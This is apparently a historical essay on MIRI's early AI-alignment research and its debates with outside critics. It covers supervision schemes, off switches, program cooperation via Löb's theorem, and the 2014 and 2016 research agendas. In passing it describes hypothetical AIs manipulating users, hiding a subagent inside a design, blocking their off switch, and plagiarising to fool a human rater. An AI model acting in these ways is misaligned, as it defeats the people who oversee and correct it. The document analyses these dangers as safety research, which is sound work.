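Karnofsky complained that everyone assumed people would give an AI a utility function and simply let it run. He thought people would first have many opportunities to test the AI, and that more advanced AI would make the philosophical problems easier to study. He considered Friendly AI so hard that MIRI had practically no chance without such AI tools. Steinhardt sided with Yudkowsky on one point, that having people supervise an AI was not yet a concrete plan. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that once he had a concrete plan he could point out "how it will kill you instead".

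Amodei suggested that the AI could explain its plans, get people's feedback and regularly forget what it had been doing. Google Maps, for example, can lose its calculations halfway through a journey and plan the rest again. Amodei thought an AI that kept little information between sessions would have less opportunity to manipulate its users. Yudkowsky replied that if people restarted the AI after it had designed a Boeing 747's wing and asked it to finish the aircraft, whatever made it manipulate them the first time would make it do so again. Forgetting could prevent a plan that depends on remembering earlier conversations, but not one that the AI would invent again each time.

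Much then depended on whether people could understand an AI's plans. Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI for a design that would cure malaria and receiving one that contained a small AI labelled as a "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei thought the planning AI's predictions of the future would reveal the hidden AI, because a world with an extra AI would look different. Yudkowsky answered that people might miss the difference, for instance if somebody had forbidden the planning AI to look more than a year ahead. He said that if Friendly AI turned out to be easier than he expected, it would be because AIs were easier to understand than he thought.

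He was wrong about which methods would succeed. He thought neural networks had "lost". When Steinhardt told him they were the most popular thing in the field, he said the newer kind differed from the mysterious networks of earlier decades. He believed researchers now preferred methods that had a theoretical justification and internals they could understand. By 2026 the most capable AIs were enormous neural networks that nobody fully understood. But this outcome supported his broader claim that researchers look first for something that works and only then try to explain it.

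### The problem MIRI chose

Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI saw the "Löbian obstacle" as a small barrier researchers would have to overcome to build safe AI. The name comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Roughly, an agent that accepts a change only if it can prove the change safe has trouble trusting a successor that uses the same proof system. Yudkowsky said that real AI might avoid the obstacle. He valued it because it was a precise problem about self-modification that other people could work on.

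Steinhardt was more interested in a question he had heard from Christiano. If an AI had unlimited computing power but didn't know its utility function, how could people build it to acquire the right one? Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, offered his own version, in which an AI must learn its utility function from a species' brains without gaining a reason to rewrite them. He thought it might be too easy, but that it was worth publishing in case he was wrong. He was therefore willing to work on learning values if someone stated the problem precisely enough.

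Yudkowsky next asked for an AI that pursues a goal but lets people press its off switch. Steinhardt suggested a computer that checks for a signal every thousand instructions and stops when it sees a 1. Yudkowsky objected that the AI could build itself another computer without this check. Steinhardt then proposed an AI that maximizes its utility but always keeps the switch working. Yudkowsky replied that it would still put its hand in the way when somebody reached for the switch. Steinhardt agreed, and thought they would have to solve easier problems first, such as how an AI should represent its own place in the world. Yudkowsky called this a reasonable approach.

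The participants also disagreed about how to interest other researchers. According to the summary MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt and Amodei thought academics could turn a problem described in ordinary English into mathematics themselves, while Yudkowsky thought MIRI had to do 50% or 80% of the work first. In another conversation that January (MIRI, 2014), Steinhardt recommended starting with the harm that badly engineered systems can cause. Muehlhauser said he had once drafted something like this under the title "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people weren't excited about the idea.

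Steinhardt wrote the first draft of the October summary. Yudkowsky thought it expressed some of his views badly and sent replacements, which Steinhardt included mostly unchanged beside his own statements. Everyone approved the final version. This took more work than posting a comment, but it let both sides state their own positions. Loosemore and Bensinger had never managed to state theirs to each other's satisfaction.

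### One question in a hundred

Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to human supervision in December 2015 on Arbital. Yudkowsky thought the safest kind of AI might be a "genie", which carries out limited orders and consults people about important effects. Christiano expected constant consultation to become impractical, especially if people needed other AIs to help them answer. He proposed turning the genie into a "pseudo-genie":

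1. Start with a genie that is safe when people supervise it.
2. Whenever it would consult a person, do so only occasionally, for example one time in 100.
3. The other 99 times, predict what the person would say and act on the prediction.

He claimed that this system would fail catastrophically only if it made an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would have failed too. He added that if the person behaved sensibly, the prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong to cause such a failure. For example, he found it hard to believe that a competent AI would predict an order to kill him.

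In *My weak claim is that the*, Yudkowsky (2015) accepted the first claim only "so long as nothing goes wrong". A person who sees one question in 100 may answer it differently from someone who has seen them all. Suppose a genie designs a factory in 100 stages. Someone who followed every stage would notice at the last one that a safety valve had disappeared, but someone who saw only the last stage might approve it. The pseudo-genie can accurately predict this second person's answer and still build a dangerous factory. It could instead predict what a fully informed person would say, but then nobody with that knowledge would be available to check the prediction.

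He also questioned what counts as an obvious mistake. He imagined ten barrels that the AI can't look into. A person says that the first nine contain red balls, so the AI predicts that the tenth does too, but it contains white ones. The prediction is reasonable given what the AI knows, but anyone who can see into the barrel will think it absurd.

Small errors might also add up. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each round that a person will raise an important objection. An AI that always predicts the most likely response will leave the objection out every time and be right in 99% of rounds. Over 100 independent rounds, the chance that a person would raise it at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The AI could avoid this mistake by choosing responses at random according to their probabilities, but it would first have to know that the objection was possible.

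Yudkowsky conceded that if a genie could reliably predict its orders in every situation, turning it into an acceptable pseudo-genie would take much less work than building the genie. But he doubted that early AIs would predict people that well. He thought an AI might learn to make a burrito without unnecessary side effects long before it could predict what people would think of the long-term effects of burrito-making AI on society.

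Christiano thought he only had to show that replacing a person with predictions added no new kind of catastrophe. In his view, if Yudkowsky thought wrong predictions would be disastrous, Yudkowsky had to explain why they would make an AI pursue alien goals instead of merely doing something people didn't quite want. Yudkowsky wanted a complete design in which nothing except a wrong prediction could kill anyone, and said Christiano had not yet presented one. He compared the task to building a space shuttle that one seal at the wrong temperature could destroy, and suspected that Christiano did not expect small faults to be so deadly.

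Christiano agreed that he and Yudkowsky differed about the probability of disaster, but he thought their practical disagreements came mostly from different approaches to research. That fits the argument they had just had, in which Christiano was trying to settle one of about ten steps and Yudkowsky did not want to grant it before seeing the rest.

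## What MIRI took from the exchanges

MIRI's papers and research agendas are better evidence of influence than its comments, because they show what it paid people to work on. If outsiders widened MIRI's thinking, these documents should include problems that outsiders raised, or at least cite their work. MIRI might also have hired some of them or withdrawn claims they had attacked. If the arguments mostly hardened the two sides' positions, the record should show people repeating the same objections and getting the same answers, and critics leaving the discussion or moving to places where MIRI's staff did not go.

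Hiring and citations are weak evidence that an exchange influenced MIRI, since MIRI could hire someone who had always agreed with it, and authors often cite work that did not change their minds. A new problem on the agenda is stronger evidence, especially if the authors say who suggested it.

### Two programs that read each other's code

A forum member's work led to a MIRI paper on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two programs play once, and each can read the other's code before choosing. Each program scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0.

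Researchers in the 1980s described a program, now called CliqueBot, that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. No defector can take advantage of it. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves. A program could simulate its opponent instead, but if the opponent does the same, neither simulation ever finishes.

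Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program called FairBot. It looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Slepnev, who did not work for MIRI, was the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate. His proof was in an unpublished draft, and the paper reproduces it with his permission. In plain steps, it works like this:

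1. Each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other one will.
2. Suppose there is a proof that both cooperate. Each program would find what it was looking for, so both would cooperate.
3. Anyone who reads the code can therefore prove the statement "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
4. According to Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X" can also prove X.
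5. There is therefore a proof that both cooperate. Each program finds it and cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate rather than defect, because each defects only if it finds no proof that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem, which creates the Löbian obstacle, here guarantees that such a proof exists. The two FairBots don't need to use the same programming language, because only what they can prove about each other matters.

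FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it scores 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

| Program | Score against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
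|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot is not the best possible program, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes it for some feature of its code. "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" also does not conclude that intelligent agents would cooperate in real life, where nobody gets a perfectly reliable copy of the other side's code and the search for a proof might take far too long.

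They developed the paper at a MIRI workshop in April 2013. They thanked Wei Dai, Nesov, Drescher, Hibbard and Steinhardt by name, and also the LessWrong readers who had commented on a draft. A version appeared at an AAAI-14 workshop, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Other researchers still use the result. For example, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the FairBot proof.

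MIRI gained from the forum here, since Slepnev, whom it did not employ, supplied the central proof. But he was working on the same kind of problem as MIRI with the same kind of mathematics, and nobody had to change their mind about how to make AI safe.

### The agenda of 2014

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the institute's first technical agenda on 23 December 2014. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, described six topics. Four were about designing an agent that reliably pursues whatever goal it has:

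- **Realistic world-models:** how an agent can learn about a world that it is part of, and find the things its goal mentions in its picture of that world.
- **Decision theory:** mainly the problem of logical counterfactuals.
- **Logical uncertainty:** the subject of Fallenstein's early forum posts.
- **Vingean reflection:** how an agent can trust a more intelligent successor whose actions it can't predict in detail.

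The fifth topic was error tolerance, which includes getting an AI to let people correct it or switch it off. The last was value specification, or how an AI can learn what people want.

The revised text, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), gives about five pages to the design of reliable agents, one to error tolerance and two to values. Soares and Fallenstein explained this emphasis with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because the position does not determine a player's next move the way one step of a calculation determines the next. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves. No computer could finish that search, but programmers could now see what their practical shortcuts were supposed to approximate.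 Soares and Fallenstein wanted to describe a similar ideal for general intelligence.

The agenda included some of the critics' ideas. Karnofsky and Carl Shulman had both expected early AIs to help with safety research, and Soares and Fallenstein agreed that AIs might do much of the later work, but argued that people first had to understand the foundations well enough to ask such AIs the right questions. They named Dai's updateless decision theory and the paper on program cooperation as promising leads. They also knew that some people thought the agenda sounded like general AI theory and should say more about constraining AIs or teaching them values. In the original version, they answered that studying their topics would make safe systems "drastically easier" to design. They softened this to "markedly easier" in the revision, without saying who had prompted the change.

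In the LessWrong thread *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one reader enjoyed the paper but doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before there were advanced machines to study. The reader had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. In 2012, Karnofsky had made much the same case for experiments. MIRI had already answered this objection in the agenda, arguing that it was better to start early and risk doing irrelevant work than to be unprepared.

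### The agenda of 2016

MIRI published a different kind of agenda in July 2016, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). It starts with systems that learn from data and focuses on eight problems in making much more capable versions of them safe.

| Problem | What they wanted | In the 2014 agenda? |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | An AI that notices when its examples don't settle a case, and asks | Yes |
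| Robust human imitation | An AI that does what a trusted person would do after some thought | No |
| Informed oversight | An AI whose actions a supervisor can judge accurately | No |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Goals about the world, not about sensor readings | Partly, under world-models |
| Conservative concepts | Concepts that leave out strange borderline cases | No |
| Impact measures | A way to penalise large side effects | Yes, as "domesticity" |
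| Mild optimization | An AI that stops when the result is good enough | No |
| Averting instrumental incentives | An AI with no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off | Yes, mainly as "corrigibility" |

Four of the eight research topics in "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" were new, and Paul Christiano had strongly influenced two of those, human imitation and informed oversight. Taylor and colleagues said so in their acknowledgments, where they thanked Christiano, and to a lesser extent Dario Amodei, for many of their initial ideas. This is the best evidence that an outsider changed what MIRI worked on.

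Informed oversight came from a difficulty in Christiano's proposals. Suppose an AI writes novels and a person rates them. Even an AI less intelligent than the person might get away with plagiarism, because copying a book is easier than finding out which book was copied. Christiano suggested that the AI produce a report to help the person judge its work, such as a list of the books it drew on. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that nobody knew what such a report should contain if the AI might also cheat in ways its designers had not imagined.

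Yudkowsky had used the tank story in his 2006 dispute with Hibbard to warn against learning from examples, but MIRI later returned to it while looking for a way to do such learning safely. In the version Taylor and colleagues told, the training photographs show Soviet tanks on sunny days and American tanks on cloudy ones. They described an existing method called KWIK, for "knows what it knows", in which a program keeps every rule that fits its examples and answers only when all the rules agree. If it sees an American tank in sunshine, the rule about tanks and the rule about brightness disagree, so it asks a person. Efficient versions existed only for simple sets of rules, and one of the rules had to be right.

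Taylor had also proposed an answer to the danger of searching too hard. Her "quantilizer" ranks its possible actions and picks one at random from, say, the best 1%. If one action in a million is disastrous but top-rated, as in the example about Christiano's approval-directed agent, a quantilizer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. This is much safer for a single decision, but over 10,000 independent decisions the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. The designers also need a range of actions in which a random choice from the best 1% is good enough for the task.

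### Who the agendas cite

The reference lists in MIRI's revised 2014 agenda and its 2016 agenda give a rough measure of whose work MIRI used. The figures below come from a hand count of every entry, ignoring book editors. "Outsiders" here means Amodei, Christiano, Dai, Goertzel, Hibbard, Karnofsky, Loosemore, Slepnev, Steinhardt and Wang.

| References | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 56 | 112 |
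| Blog posts, forum posts and online comments | 2 | 7 |
| Posts on LessWrong | 1 | 0 |
| Works with at least one of the outsiders as an author | 3 | 8 |
| The same, leaving out anything Christiano wrote or co-wrote | 0 | 1 |
| Works that MIRI published or its staff wrote | 20 | 6 |

Six of the seven online items in the 2016 list are posts from Christiano's blog, and the other is a comment by Stuart Russell on the website Edge. The only LessWrong post in the 2014 list is by Rob Bensinger, who worked for MIRI. Apart from Christiano's work, the only item in either list by an outsider is Hibbard's paper on model-based utility functions, which Taylor and colleagues cited as an attempt to give an AI goals about the world.

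These numbers understate some people's influence. Soares and Fallenstein, for instance, named Dai in the text but cited a paper by Daniel Hintze for Dai's theory. By 2016 MIRI had still not started reading its LessWrong critics, though it was reading much more widely. The largest change between the lists was the drop in MIRI's own work, from more than a third of the works cited in 2014 to about one in twenty in 2016, when most were academic papers on machine learning.

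### Why MIRI added a second agenda

MIRI (2016) announced in May, two months before the paper came out, that Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, then half the research team, would spend most of the next year on machine learning. The rest would continue with the 2014 agenda. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) confirmed in July that the institute would divide its time about equally between the two. In August, MIRI (2016) described error tolerance and value specification as much higher priorities than before.

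When asked that October what had changed, Soares said the overall strategy was much the same. He, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had drafted the 2014 agenda when they were MIRI's only full-time researchers. Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch had since joined, and they wrote an agenda that reflected their own views. Soares added that everyone had also changed their minds slightly in response to evidence, and that some of the problems were old ones that had not fitted into the first agenda.

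The evidence probably included the progress of deep learning, which trains large neural networks. Taylor and colleagues mentioned a program that had just beaten a human champion at Go. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from that summer, Taylor assumed that future AI would resemble existing machine learning in many ways. The slides MIRI (2016) published for an August workshop added that it was useful to plan for general AI within 20 years. If powerful AI is coming that soon, researchers have less time to replace machine learning with something they understand better.

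Money is a less convincing explanation for MIRI's new machine learning agenda. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. Open Philanthropy's account of the grant already mentions the agenda, so the grant did not cause it. MIRI may still have hoped that machine learning research would appeal to funders.

New staff and deep learning best explain the timing of the change, and Christiano supplied part of its content. Any effect of Karnofsky's essay or Loosemore's posts is harder to find. But Yudkowsky's view did change. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, he said in October 2013 that people might take useful parts out of an AI built without regard to safety, but probably could not add a safe design on top of the whole system. Three years later he co-wrote an agenda that started from ordinary machine learning.

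### Whom MIRI hired

MIRI recruited several of the people who worked on its mathematics. Fallenstein wrote forum posts before joining the staff, and co-wrote the 2014 agenda. LaVictoire was an outside mathematician when he co-wrote the program-cooperation paper, and Critch gave comments on it. Both later joined MIRI and co-wrote the 2016 agenda. Mihály Bárász, who also co-wrote the cooperation paper, had agreed to join by October 2016. So had Abram Demski, whose work on logical uncertainty Soares and Fallenstein had cited two years earlier.

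MIRI hired or recruited three of Yudkowsky's five coauthors on the cooperation paper. This shows that an outsider could join MIRI by solving the problems it cared about, but not that MIRI welcomed people who thought those were the wrong problems. Karnofsky, Loosemore, Wang, Steinhardt and Amodei never joined the staff. Hibbard was a research associate, but he was the critic whose later work most resembled MIRI's. Muehlhauser moved the other way, leaving MIRI in 2015 to work for GiveWell.

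New recruits could still disagree with their colleagues. Soares said that some differences between the agendas came from real differences in intuition. Hiring therefore widened MIRI's research, even if MIRI mostly hired people who already took its worries seriously.

### Dewey's doubts about agent design

The disagreement about MIRI's original mathematics continued. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, wrote a long assessment of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent designs" in its 2014 agenda. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for this research, but none of their attempts seemed both persuasive and faithful to MIRI's views. He instead used the simple argument that if people don't understand how an AI should reason, they will make many mistakes in designing it, and even a small mistake could be catastrophic.

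Dewey agreed with much of this. He thought that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying and that some mistakes would be disastrous. But he gave only about a 20% chance that MIRI's research, even if it matured, would significantly help people build safe AI in a world with little other safety research. Allowing for other research, he lowered his estimate to about 10%.

Dewey knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. AIXI, the obvious candidate, had at most inspired some researchers. Few AI researchers were enthusiastic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and the reviews were unfavourable overall. Dewey thought MIRI's unusual way of writing explained only some of this, because the reviewers mostly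 understood the papers and a few were impressed by parts of them.

Dewey preferred training AIs to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. Such an AI might not need a perfect model of human values. If it understood people well enough to know that it should ask them and not manipulate them, they could correct its other mistakes. He admitted that hardly anyone had worked on this and that his arguments were loose.

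Soares replied that MIRI did not expect an AI's code to be free of bugs. He worried about early decisions that look minor and are hard to undo. His example was the programming language C, which marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. Programs that mishandle the marker can read or overwrite the wrong part of memory, and this choice from the early 1970s was still causing security holes decades later.

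He also wrote that a serious flaw would most likely just stop an AI from working, or make it misbehave so obviously that its developers would not release it. This view was much closer to Amodei's suggestion in 2013 than Yudkowsky's answer had been.

Dewey asked which particular failures the research would prevent. Soares said the problems on the agenda usually didn't correspond simply to ways an AI could go wrong. He expected a better understanding of how AIs reason to help with many dangers at once, as probability theory helps with many problems in machine learning. That is a fair description of basic science, but it makes the research very hard for a funder to judge. Dewey and Soares argued more politely and used numbers, but they were still debating the value of formal theory, as Steinhardt and Yudkowsky had four years earlier.

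Dewey thought MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy that philosophers had unfairly neglected, and a 10% chance of the work being very useful was enough for him to support some of it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size. He also noticed that outside researchers were much more interested in value specification and in AIs that accept correction. Both topics were central to the 2016 agenda, so MIRI and its critics had found at least some problems they both wanted to work on.

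### MIRI's change of course

Taylor left MIRI in 2017, and the institute began new research that it mostly kept private. In December 2020 it announced that this research had largely failed. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. In January 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its main work and called for an international halt to the development of more advanced AI.

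The failure of MIRI's research does not settle who was right in 2013. The approach may have been wrong, as several critics had expected, or a handful of people may have had too little time for a very hard problem. MIRI did not come to agree with the critics either, since it was at least as pessimistic about making AI safe through training. Companies have used learning from human feedback to make their models far more helpful and better behaved, but the argument in 2013 was about AIs much more capable than the people supervising them.
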